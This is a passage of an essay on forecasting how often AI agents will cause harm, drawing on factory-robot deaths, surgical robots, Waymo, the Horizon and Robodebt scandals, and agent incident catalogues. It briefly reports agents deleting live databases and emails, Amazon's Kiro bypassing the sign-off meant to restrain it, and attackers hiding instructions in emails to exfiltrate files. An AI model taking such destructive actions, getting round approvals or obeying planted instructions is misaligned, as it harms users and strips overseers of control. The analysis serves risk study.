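Layne does not report how many robots were in use, so calculating a death rate requires assuming a number. The worldwide total was between 2.5 and 3.5 million in about 2021, according to industry figures cited in *OUTPUT*, an article on robots and dance. The American total was a fraction of that, and smaller still in the 1990s. The table is based on an assumed average of 100,000 to 200,000 robots in the United States. Yearly figures would be better where they are available.

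| Case | Deaths | Assumed average number of robots | Robot-years | Deaths per million robot-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 in 26 years | 200,000 | 5.2 million | 8 |
| Middle | 41 in 26 years | 150,000 | 3.9 million | 11 |
| High | 61 in 24 years | 100,000 | 2.4 million | 25 |

Allowing for chance widens the range to between 6 and 33. The low and middle cases also contain a mismatch, because the 41 deaths include seven involving mobile robots, such as guided forklifts, which totals for industrial robots often leave out. Counting only the 34 deaths involving stationary robots reduces the low case to 6.5.

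Japan's earlier record provides a rough check. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) puts the number of robots in Japan at more than 90,000. If that was about the average over the nine years in which ten people died, the rate was 12 deaths per million robot-years, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 23. This is close to the American estimate for later decades, so the comparison shows no sign of an early peak in the death rate. But it could easily miss one, because the two countries may have counted different machines as robots and Japan's ministry may have failed to record some deaths.

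### What non-fatal injuries add

Injuries were frequent enough to measure much sooner than deaths. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish finding of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, or 25,000 per million robots a year. That is between 1,000 and 3,000 times the American death rates in the table. In another Swedish count from the 1970s, 270 robots had 15 accidents in two and a half years. At ten deaths per million robot-years, those 270 robots would have averaged one death every 370 years.

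The Swedish figures also show how much reporting matters. One American car company reported only 16 non-fatal robot accidents in about 24 years. At the Swedish rate, it would have had 300 even if it had used an average of just 500 robots. It seems more likely that the company recorded only some of its accidents than that its factories were safer.

Injury records also show which tasks are dangerous. Of 36 accidents in a later Swedish survey, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 while someone was repairing, programming or setting up the robot. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analyzed accidents in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. Workers often can't switch the robot off first, because programming and testing may require it to move.

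Comparing countries is harder. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 injuries to robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, and describes the yearly number as more than twice that in OECD countries. But Korea uses many robots in its factories, so the higher count cannot show that its robots are more dangerous.

In the United States, employers must report the most serious injuries to the federal government. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) studied 77 of these reports from 2015 to 2022 that involved robots. The paper recommended guards that detect individual hands and limbs, and measures to prevent finger amputations once contact has occurred. A forecaster who looked only at deaths would miss this hazard, because finger amputations are rarely fatal.

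The largest collection of American robot-injury records comes from Ohio's state insurer. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, only one of them for a death. About 85 per cent of the claims involved no more than a week off work. Six people left permanently unable to work accounted for almost half of the $8.3 million total cost. A forecast of only the expected number of injuries would not show how much of the cost came from so few people.

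Many of the injuries had little to do with how the robot behaved. Falls and overexertion, such as lifting heavy parts, made up 31 per cent of the claims. The robot was off in 28 per cent of the cases where the record showed whether it had power. Forecasters who use robot injuries as a guide to AI agents should leave most of these out, since a software agent has no heavy parts to lift.

Claims fell by about half over the 20 years, although the number of robots almost certainly rose. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards helped. They could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Their data also leave out injuries at most very large employers, which insure themselves. They cite studies of developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after factories adopted robots and fell later as safety regulation took effect. These studies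 support the idea of early danger better than the death counts do, though the early rise may be due more to inexperienced factories than to new machines.

### Robots outside the fence

Some newer robots work beside people or move among them, and Ohio's claims include injuries involving some of these robots. Suresh and colleagues classed 76 per cent of the claims as "collaborative", but this label describes the kind of work, including welding and assembly, so it also covers conventional robots. The figure therefore doesn't show that robots built to work alongside people caused most of the injuries.

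The data on cages have a similar limitation. The robot had no cage in 336 claims and had one in 150, while the other 590 records lacked this information. If half of Ohio's robots had cages, the uncaged robots would have had more than twice the injury rate of the caged ones. If only a quarter had cages, the uncaged robots' rate would have been about 25 per cent lower. Comparing the rates therefore requires knowing what share of the robots had cages.

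Mobile robots were involved in 6 per cent of the Ohio claims in which the type of robot was clear, compared with 17 per cent of the deaths in Layne's study. Accidents with heavy moving machines may be more likely to kill, but the 17 per cent represents only seven deaths, which is too few to be confident, and the two records cover different places and years.

The Ohio data end before companies began trying out humanoid robots in factories, so they contain no injury rate for humanoids. A humanoid that walks among workers has no fixed area to fence off. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall over, so an ordinary emergency stop may create a new danger. A robot arm bolted to the floor has neither problem, so the older death rate is a poor starting point for humanoids.

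A fence can greatly reduce deaths. Suppose workers spend ten hours a year within reach of each conventional robot while it can move, and the death rate is ten per million robot-years. That is 10 million hours of exposure per million robot-years, so there is one death per million hours. If someone worked beside each robot for 2,000 hours a year at the same danger per hour, the rate would be 2,000 deaths per million robot-years, 200 times higher. The real increase should be much smaller, because designers limit the speed and force of robots meant to work near people, and repairs are probably more dangerous than routine work. But the death rate for conventional robots can't be used to estimate how well those limits work.

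### What plays the part of the fence for an agent

Limits on a software agent's access serve the same purpose as the fence around an industrial robot. A company can let the agent work on a copy of a database, cap its spending, or require a person to approve each payment. The agent can then make many mistakes without harming anyone. Replit's coding agent did damage because it had access to a live database, and the same command run on a test copy would not have harmed the founder.

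Repairs are risky for agents too. When something breaks, an engineer may give an agent broad permissions to fix it quickly, much as a factory worker might climb over a barrier to clear a jam. Amazon's agent Kiro was fixing a bug when it took a cloud service offline.

Kiro's case also differs from the factory deaths in that Kiro itself bypassed the sign-off meant to restrain it. In the factories, people usually got past the robot's fence, while the robot stayed where it was. An agent's safeguards therefore have to hold against the agent as well as against hurried staff, and the factory record provides no evidence about how often agents will get past them.

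When a company removes the limits, the harm rate may rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes. Suppose an agent has made ten harmful errors in 10 million tasks, all in the 1 per cent of tasks where it had access to live systems. The rate is one per million tasks overall but one per 10,000 with live access. Giving the agent live access in every task could produce 1,000 harmful errors over the next 10 million. The number would be lower if the company had reserved live access for its hardest jobs, and higher if staff stopped checking the agent's work.

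A forecaster should therefore ask how many tasks in a trial gave the agent live access, and calculate the harm rate from those alone. If an agent completed a million tasks without harm but had live access in only 5,000, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one harmful error per 1,700 live tasks. Using all million tasks would give a limit of one per 330,000, about 200 times too low.

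## Choosing the reference class and its weight

A hospital that wants to forecast harm from a new scheduling agent could compare it with medical devices, because the agent affects patients. It could also use hospital software, products built on language models, or the human schedulers whose work the agent takes over. Each group has a different harm rate, and the formulas for calculating them don't determine which group to use.

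### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. An insurer may know that a customer is 50 years old, smokes and lives by the sea, but 50-year-olds, smokers and seaside residents all have different death rates. The insurer has to choose a class before it can calculate the customer's risk, and probability theory has no rule for making that choice.

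Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works well for life insurance. For a new agent, the narrowest class might be scheduling agents built on the same model and used in similar hospitals, a class with no statistics. Widening the class until the statistics become reliable brings in machines that have little in common with the agent. Two classes can also be equally narrow. If hospital software and language-model agents have different harm rates, and nobody has data on products that are both, Reichenbach's rule gives no answer.

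Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects all the main definitions of probability, though some philosophers thought it affected only people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide that belief. Hájek's remedy is to make every probability conditional, so that a forecaster gives the chance of a death given that the agent belongs to a stated class. No single number is then the true one, but the forecaster still has to choose which to act on.

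The choice of reference class can affect a forecast more than anything else. Freitas-Groff (2023) used several reference classes to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined and interpreted.

### The outside view

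The psychologist Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated his own team slightly below average. Kahneman recounts in McKinsey Quarterly that the team debated this for a few minutes and carried on. They took another eight years to finish the textbook, which nobody ever used.

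Kahneman distinguished the *inside view*, an estimate built from the details of a plan, from the *outside view*, an estimate built from the results of similar cases. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes *reference class forecasting*, a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, then finds the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project within it.

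The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. On average, railways had cost 45 per cent more than forecast and roads 20 per cent more. A planner who mistakenly used the road figure for a railway would still have set a budget within a fifth of the average outcome. Choosing the wrong class causes a fairly small error when the possible classes are that close together.

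Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent. But he argues that most projects are new only to the organisation attempting them. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) defines *uniqueness bias* as planners' tendency to see their project as more singular than it is, and reports that managers who think this way perform significantly worse. The belief may not be the cause, since managers may also call a project unique because it is unusually hard. A hospital may think its agent is unprecedented when 300 other hospitals have already used it for a year. Those deployments would be a far better reference class than any older machine.

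The first hospital to use an agent has no such class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that human extinction from AI has no reference class, but calls this "a matter of degree". They describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses to car accidents, where the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20 per cent, then to political upheavals and finally to extinction. Many agent failures, such as deleted files or wrong payments, belong near car accidents on this spectrum because they happen often enough to be counted. Deaths caused by software agents belong further towards the extinction end.

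Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk) distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, cars, surgical robots and factory robots are analogies for a software agent. Their accident records can suggest what might go wrong, but whether they can also supply a rate of harm depends partly on how well each record would have predicted the others.

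### Three records in one unit

We compare the older records by deaths per million hours of use. None of the sources gives hours, so for the table we assume that self-driving cars average 20 miles per hour including stops, a surgical robot works for two hours per operation, a Therac-25 was in service for 2,000 hours a year, and a factory robot runs for 4,000 hours a year.

| Record | Deaths | Conversion to hours | Deaths per million hours |
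|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2 | 271.3 million miles ÷ 20 = 13.6 million | 0.15 |
| Uber | 1 | 3 million miles ÷ 20 = 0.15 million | 6.7 |
| Surgical robots, all reported deaths | 144 | 1.745 million operations × 2 = 3.5 million | 41 |
| Surgical robots, deaths with a reported malfunction | 5 | 3.5 million, as above | 1.4 |
| Therac-25 | 3 | 47 machine-years × 2,000 = 0.094 million | 32 |
| US factory robots | 41 | 3.9 million robot-years × 4,000 = 15,600 million | 0.0026 |

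Better figures for hours would change these rates by a factor of two or three. The number of factory robots is also uncertain. Control Design reports about 293,000 in the United States in 2019, but the robot industry's federation says that the data up to 2010 were only for North America as a whole (IFR, 2025). These errors are small compared with the differences between technologies. Even counting only deaths with a reported malfunction, the rate for surgical robots is more than 500 times the rate for factory robots.

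A forecaster who knew two of the three rates could have predicted the third with their geometric mean, which is the midpoint when differences are measured as ratios. The mean for Waymo and surgical robots (counting only malfunction deaths) would have been about 170 times too high for factory robots. The mean for Waymo and factory robots would have been about 70 times too low for surgical robots. The mean for surgical and factory robots would have been within a factor of 2.5 of Waymo's rate, but this is weak evidence for the method, because one of any three numbers lies between the other two. That same mean would have been about 110 times too low for Uber.

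Rates also differ widely within a technology. Uber's and Waymo's are far apart, and among medical devices, the Therac-25's rate is more than 20 times that of surgical robots with a reported malfunction. Knowing that a machine is a self-driving car or a medical device therefore leaves most of the uncertainty about its rate.

The hours aren't comparable even in a common unit, because people spend so little time near factory robots. If people spend ten hours a year within reach of each robot, the rate is about 1.1 deaths per million of those hours, almost the same as for surgical robots. Factory robots look either by far the safest of these machines or about average, depending on which hours the forecaster counts.

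Forecasters could also predict deaths from more common events, such as injuries. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that astronomers estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. This works because physics fixes the relationship between size and frequency. In accident records, the ratio of deaths to injuries varies widely. Surgical robots had one reported death for every 10 reported injuries, Waymo had one for about every 90 injury crashes, and Ohio's factory robots had one for every 1,076 injury claims. Part of the difference comes from how each database defines an injury, but a forecaster who used the wrong ratio could be off by a factor of 100.

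The three records also differ on whether the machines were more dangerous at first. Waymo's airbag crashes per mile roughly halved and deaths per factory robot may have fallen, but reported injuries and deaths per robotic operation stayed level. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the rate of all reported events in robotic surgery rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. Changes in reporting probably explain much of this rise. None of the records clearly shows that the machines killed more people per use at first.

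Measured in calendar time, a technology's early years can pass without a disaster. Goedecke notes in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* that the first railway disaster with mass casualties came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive, and the first such airline disaster 11 years after the first passenger flight. Adding those delays to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would put the first comparable AI disaster between 2033 and 2039. But the delays partly reflect how slowly railways and airlines grew, so they are a poor guide for a technology that spreads faster.

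### How agents differ from the older machines

Suppose a forecaster takes a rate from one of these records anyway. Eight differences between the older machines and agents would bias the forecast.

| Feature | Difference | Effect on a forecast from older records |
|---|---|---|
| Physical contact | Cars and robots can crush or cut people, and most software agents can't | Too high for deaths |
| Bounded setting | Fences, operating rooms and mapped streets limit older machines, while an agent can act wherever its access allows | Too low |
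| Countable unit of use | Miles and operations are fairly uniform, while one task may be a reminder and another a month's payroll | Wrong in either direction |
| Pre-market review | Regulators screened the medical devices, but nobody may have screened the agent | Too low |
| Attackers | Accidents with older machines rarely involved anyone trying to cause harm | Too low |
| Identical copies | One fault can affect every user of an agent at the same time | Range too narrow |
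| Frequent updates | An agent may change many times a year | Wrong in either direction, and soon out of date |
| Speed of adoption | Older machines spread slowly, which left time for repairs | Too low for the first year |

Agents read material that strangers write, so an attacker can hide an instruction in an email or a web page, and an agent that obeys it may send the attacker private files. Factory robots of the 1980s took no instructions from strangers. An agent's harm rate also depends on how much attackers stand to gain, so it can rise even if the agent and its tasks stay the same.

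Using identical copies of an agent affects the range of likely harm more than the average. Suppose an agent used in 1,000 hospitals causes an average of one death a year. If the deaths are independent, a given year has a 37 per cent chance of no deaths and about a 1 in 9 million chance of ten or more. If instead all the deaths come from a shared fault that appears on average once in 20 years and kills 20 people, the average is still one death a year, but the first year has a 95 per cent chance of no deaths and a 5 per cent chance of 20. A forecaster who assumed independence would have given 20 deaths almost no chance.

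The faster a technology is deployed, the less time there is to learn from its first failures. JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries* reports that the number of factory robots in use in China rose from about 256,000 to 649,000 in the three years to 2018. Even at that pace, engineers could fix faults found in one year's robots before building the next year's. A company can give a new agent to hundreds of thousands of users in a day, so a large share of its first-year use may come before anyone has found its faults.

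Four of the eight features make an older rate too low for new AI agents, and only one, the lack of physical contact, makes it too high. But that one feature might reduce deaths a thousandfold and outweigh all the others, so the older rate could still be too high for deaths. It doesn't offer the same protection against losing money or data.

### Harm without machinery

Older software is a closer comparison for agents that handle accounts or benefits. The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Because of faults, the software recorded shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office demanded that the people who ran the branches repay the money. Courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, false accounting and similar offences. In 2025, the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because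 of the scandal.

If Horizon ran in an average of 14,000 branches, each open for 2,500 hours a year, over the 16 years to 2015, the thirteen deaths linked to it occurred over 560 million hours. That is 0.023 deaths per million hours, about nine times the rate for factory robots. The number of branches is an assumption, and each death is linked to the software through decisions by investigators and prosecutors. Even so, software may have been linked to more deaths per hour than machines that can physically crush a person.

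Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for overpaid welfare recipients. It divided many recipients' annual income evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Someone who had worked for six months and then honestly claimed benefits for the next six appeared to have hidden income. The government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people.

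Estimates of how many suicides followed Robodebt vary widely. Goedecke thinks the number is at least three and plausibly in the tens or hundreds, but probably below 2,000. The 2,000 figure comes from government data on deaths from all causes among people who had received letters about possible debts. Comparing suicide rates with the general population wouldn't settle the number either. At Australia's usual rate of about 12 suicides per 100,000 people a year, around 50 of 400,000 people would take their own lives each year without Robodebt. The scheme could have caused dozens more deaths that nobody could identify from the yearly totals.

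Horizon kept accounts and Robodebt applied a fixed formula, so neither was an AI agent. But both caused harm because an institution trusted the computer over the people who complained about it, and institutions could trust an agent in the same way. Goedecke, a software engineer, expects the first major agent disaster to be "some kind of AI-powered Robodebt", in which an agent wrongly pursues debts, denies healthcare cover or evicts tenants. That is a guess about the type of disaster, with no estimate of how often it would happen.

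Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a software error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had installed new code on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the last one. On that server, an instruction meant for the new code started an obsolete program, which kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had been filled. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the obsolete program to run on all eight.

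An agent that pays bills or trades shares could fail much as Knight's software did. A forecaster can use Knight's loss to judge how bad such a failure might be, but not how likely it is. Estimating the likelihood would require a count of the times trading firms have updated their software without a large loss, and nobody keeps one.

### The rollouts nobody remembers

Horizon, Robodebt and Knight Capital are easy to recall because they went badly. A forecaster who builds a reference class from memory will include most of the disasters and few of the systems that worked. This error is called *selection on the outcome*. Suppose 2,000 public bodies automated their payment checks, and four of the systems led to a suicide. The true base rate is 0.2 per cent, but a forecaster who remembers all four disasters and only six of the successes will calculate 40 per cent.

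Selection can also hide failures. Kahneman's expert remembered the teams that gave up. If he had worked from a list of published textbooks, every team on it would have finished, and a 40 per cent risk of failure would have looked like zero.

The solution is to choose the reference class before looking at outcomes, using a list compiled for another purpose. The recall study described earlier started with 950 AI-enabled devices that regulators had cleared and then checked which ones manufacturers had recalled. For public-sector agents, a forecaster could start from procurement records. The three older technologies in this comparison didn't come from such a list. Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since the 1980s, but they seldom feature in warnings about AI, perhaps because few have hurt anyone.

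Even a complete list can miss harm that takes years to emerge. The High Court in London did not rule until 2019 that Horizon's faults could have caused the false shortfalls. Anyone who compiled a reference class of government and post-office software in 2005 would have counted Horizon as a success, and some systems that now look harmless may also have caused harm that no one has recognized yet.

### Weighing a system's own record against its class

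Once an agent has a record of its own, the forecaster must decide how far to trust it. Actuaries use a credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1:

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the system's exposure, and K is the exposure at which the system's own rate and the class rate get equal weight. The forecast is Z times the system's own rate plus (1 − Z) times the class rate.

K is the average variance of each member's results, per unit of exposure, divided by the variance of the true rates across members of the class. Under the Poisson model, the first variance equals the average rate. Suppose scheduling agents wrongly cancel an average of 4 operations per million tasks, and a new one has cancelled 8 in its first million. If the true rates of such agents have a standard deviation of 1 per million, K is 4/1², or 4 million tasks. Z is then 1/5, and the forecast is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 per million.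 If the standard deviation is 4, K is only 4/4², or 250,000 tasks. Z rises to 0.8 and the forecast to 7.2, because a forecaster should rely less on the class average when the members differ more.

(The gamma-Poisson update gives the same result, with the prior's exposure b as K.)

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) calculated these weights for Waymo's taxis in four US metropolitan areas. The data cover 648 crashes in an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, or 5.59 per million miles. They include every reportable crash that happened while the software was driving, however minor and whoever was at fault. An earlier study found a much lower rate of liability claims, about 0.43 per million miles.

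| City | Crashes | Own rate per million miles | Credibility weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin's record covers only 7.3 million miles, so its estimate falls most of the way from 10.15 to the average.

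These weights are surprisingly low for cities with so many crashes. If the counts had varied only as much as the Poisson model predicts, K would have been less than a million miles and every weight above 0.9. Jang measured how much the rates varied between software versions and quarters within each city, and found far more variation than that. Even with many crashes, a city's past rate is a poor guide if the rate keeps changing. But some of the variation may be artificial. About 99 per cent of the crashes involved one software version, and the mileage figures Jang used are not broken down by version, so the rates for the other versions are unreliable.

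Jang also tried to predict each city's crashes from the other three. A single pooled rate predicted poorly, even though all four cities had the same company, similar cars and nearly identical software. In Phoenix, the other cities' combined rate implies about 345 crashes, but only 134 happened. Models that allowed for differences between cities did much better.

The forecasts for cities without a record are less convincing. Jang's middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver run from 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, about an eighth to a fifth of the average in the existing cities. They are probably this low because the forecasts leave out the effect of the dominant software version, which raises the crash rate about sixfold in the model. The 95 per cent range for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold difference. That range includes the existing cities' average, so a cautious insurer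 would learn more from it than from the middle estimate.

Austin's record gets a weight of 0.12, and the other 0.88 goes to Waymo's record in similar cities. Those cities are a much closer class for Austin than surgical robots are for a scheduling agent, so the 0.12 is not a reason to rely on older technologies. When members of a class differ as much as the older technologies do, K is small, and the class should get little weight once a system has a substantial record of its own.

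The rates for Waymo, surgical robots with a reported malfunction and factory robots average 0.53 deaths per million hours, with a variance of 0.62. Dividing the mean by the variance gives a rough estimate for K of 0.85 million hours. If a million people each used an agent for ten hours, its own record would cover 10 million hours and have a weight of 0.92. Three rates are too few to estimate a variance well, and leaving out surgical robots raises K to about 7 million hours and lowers the weight to 0.58. Both weights also assume that every death is recorded. If only a tenth were, the effective exposure would be a million hours, and the weights would fall to 0.54 and 0.12.

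Giving more weight to the older technologies that most resemble agents may improve forecasts, but with only three to compare, the records can't test a forecaster's judgement that medical devices, say, deserve twice the weight of cars. Jang tested a version of this kind of weighting on four cities, using road layouts, pedestrian numbers and past crashes to measure how alike they were. The measure predicted no better than treating all four as equally similar. Simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities to show an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity.

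## Measuring the harm agents have done so far

Once agents have a substantial record of their own, forecasters should give it more weight than the records of cars, surgical robots and factory machines. Researchers have already collected hundreds of agent incidents, but they rarely know how many tasks agents completed without incident.

### Deaths

As of early December 2026, no prominent news report appears to have attributed a death to an action a software agent took through its tools. Such a death may still have happened, because a death caused by, for example, a mistake in scheduling care can look natural.

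Many of the deaths in news about AI followed a conversation. Landymore (2026), in *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"*, reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of a young mother. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, asks whether an AI can incite someone to violence. A person takes the final action in such cases, so they need a separate count, with conversations as the exposure. A forecaster can't use the frequency of harmful conversations to predict how often an agent will cancel the wrong operation. Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026) concerns military software for surveillance and targeting. Those deaths also need a separate count, because a strike that kills its intended target isn't an accident.

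The lack of known deaths is weak evidence that the death rate is low, because nobody has published how many tasks agents have completed or what share of deaths would become known. Calculating an upper limit with the rule of three requires both figures.

### Lost data and lost money

Data loss is the most common harm so far. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found 72 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent's action caused harm in real use. The agent destroyed data in 32 of them and disclosed data in ten.

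Three agents caused harm without anyone attacking them. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club. An assistant called OpenClaw had instructions only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost those instructions when it condensed its working memory, and then deleted more than 200 emails. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet sent away $441,000, apparently after a mix-up over units.

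### How the Agent Incident Registry collected its records

The Agent Incident Registry is larger, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, legal records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They required every record to have a source they could open and a supporting quotation, and set aside 52 leads without such a source.

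One researcher labelled the 487 records and a second checked them all. The second could see the first's labels, so we don't know how often two people working independently would have chosen the same label. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a reason to make agents look dangerous. However, they insist that the registry can't measure how dangerous agents are.

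Each record covers one event, campaign or vulnerability, however many people it affected. A malware campaign with thousands of victims therefore counts the same as one person's lost photographs. The registry also leaves out older kinds of AI that decide eligibility, so it would miss many deaths from wrong decisions about care or benefits.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realized harm |
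|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In some of these records, a person acted on an AI's output or an attacker stole data from the system. Others involve vehicles and similar machines. Kumar and colleagues therefore concentrate on 336 records in which a generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, acted by itself. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realized harm.

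### Why 24 per cent is not the risk of using an agent

Kumar and colleagues do not treat the 24 per cent as a risk because the registry does not record tasks that went well. The 81 harmful events would mean a harm rate of one per million if they had happened in 81 million tasks, but one per billion if they had happened in 81 billion. The 24 per cent would be the same in both cases, because it is calculated only from incidents.

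The share of records that involve realized harm also depends on how many harmless failures researchers choose to publish. If they published another 100 demonstrations, the share would fall to 19 per cent even if the agents themselves did not change. The largest source, a security research website, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realized harm. Excluding that website raises the share to 31 per cent, and excluding the ten largest sources, which supplied half of the records, raises it to 40 per cent.

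The ordinary 95 per cent interval for 81 of 336 records is 20 to 29 per cent, but it assumes that the records are independent. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for records that came from the same source, the interval widened to 15 to 38 per cent. Both intervals describe only the registry's contents.

The catalogues also disagree about how often attackers cause the harm. Of the 81 harmful events in the registry, 44 were attacks in real use and 34 were failures with no attacker. But Wang and colleagues found an attacker in only ten of their 72 harmful incidents. They put ten attack campaigns known from threat reports in a separate group, and adding these would raise the total to only 20 of 82. Different rules about what to include presumably explain the rest of the gap. A forecaster who relied on one catalogue could conclude that attackers cause most harmful events or only a small share of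 them, depending on the catalogue.

### The gap between assistants and autonomous agents

In the registry, 8 per cent of the records for assistants involved realized harm, compared with 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. This difference is weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous once the records are split into real events (attacks in real use and failures with no attacker) and reports of what could go wrong (disclosed vulnerabilities and demonstrations).

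| Type of system | Harm in all records | Harm in real events | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Asks for approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Among real events, 86 per cent of those involving assistants and 91 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems included harm. The overall gap in harm between the two types is almost entirely due to real events making up only 7 of the 83 assistant records but 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every type of system had the same mix of sources, they got 42 per cent for assistants, 41 for systems that ask for approval, 34 for semi-autonomous systems and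 45 for fully autonomous ones.

Another problem is that Kumar and colleagues base the autonomy labels on how independently a system acted in the event, so the same product can appear at several levels. An agent that deletes a database without asking gets a higher label than one that asks first and is told no. In the second case, asking first both prevents the harm and lowers the label.

Fully autonomous agents may well do more harm per task, because nobody checks their work before it takes effect. To test this, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents complete at each level of autonomy.

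### Counting harm without counting use

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, calls this gap the denominator problem. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), he notes that reported harm could double because systems fail more often, because reporting or detection has improved, or because use has doubled. He regards autonomous vehicles as the one area of AI that largely avoids the problem, because regulators can obtain data on both crashes and miles driven.

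To measure how often AI contributes to injuries in hospitals, people would first have to agree on what to divide the injuries by. Santoro describes three options: every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose 10,000 hospital stays each involve 300 AI outputs and five such decisions, and AI contributes to ten injuries in total. The rate is then one injury per 300,000 outputs, one per 5,000 decisions or one per 1,000 stays. All three figures are accurate, so a company could truthfully cite the first while a patients' group cited the last.

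The two best-known general databases count news reports. The AI Incident Database's entry numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a police officer who misused a licence-plate reader system to track a woman, and no agent was involved. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also includes potential dangers, so its total can rise without anyone being harmed.

Even catalogues limited to agents don't show whether agents have become more dangerous or are just used more. Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, a sevenfold rise per month. If monthly use of agents also rose sevenfold, and incidents were as likely to be reported, the rate per task didn't change.

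### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare two periods when nobody has complete records. The analyst begins with a question in a fixed form: how many *risk events* occur in a given *timeframe* among a given *subject* with a given *opportunity* for harm? For agents, the question might be "Each year, how many coding agents with access to live databases delete data that their users wanted to keep?" This wording excludes demonstrations and agents that work only on test copies.

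The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, preferably by measuring them directly, otherwise by combining indirect sources, and failing that by using experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst then uses the two trends together to place the question in one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
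|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Underreporting distorts an estimated incident rate, but it doesn't distort the trend between periods as long as the share of incidents reported stays the same. That share probably changes after a widely publicised incident.

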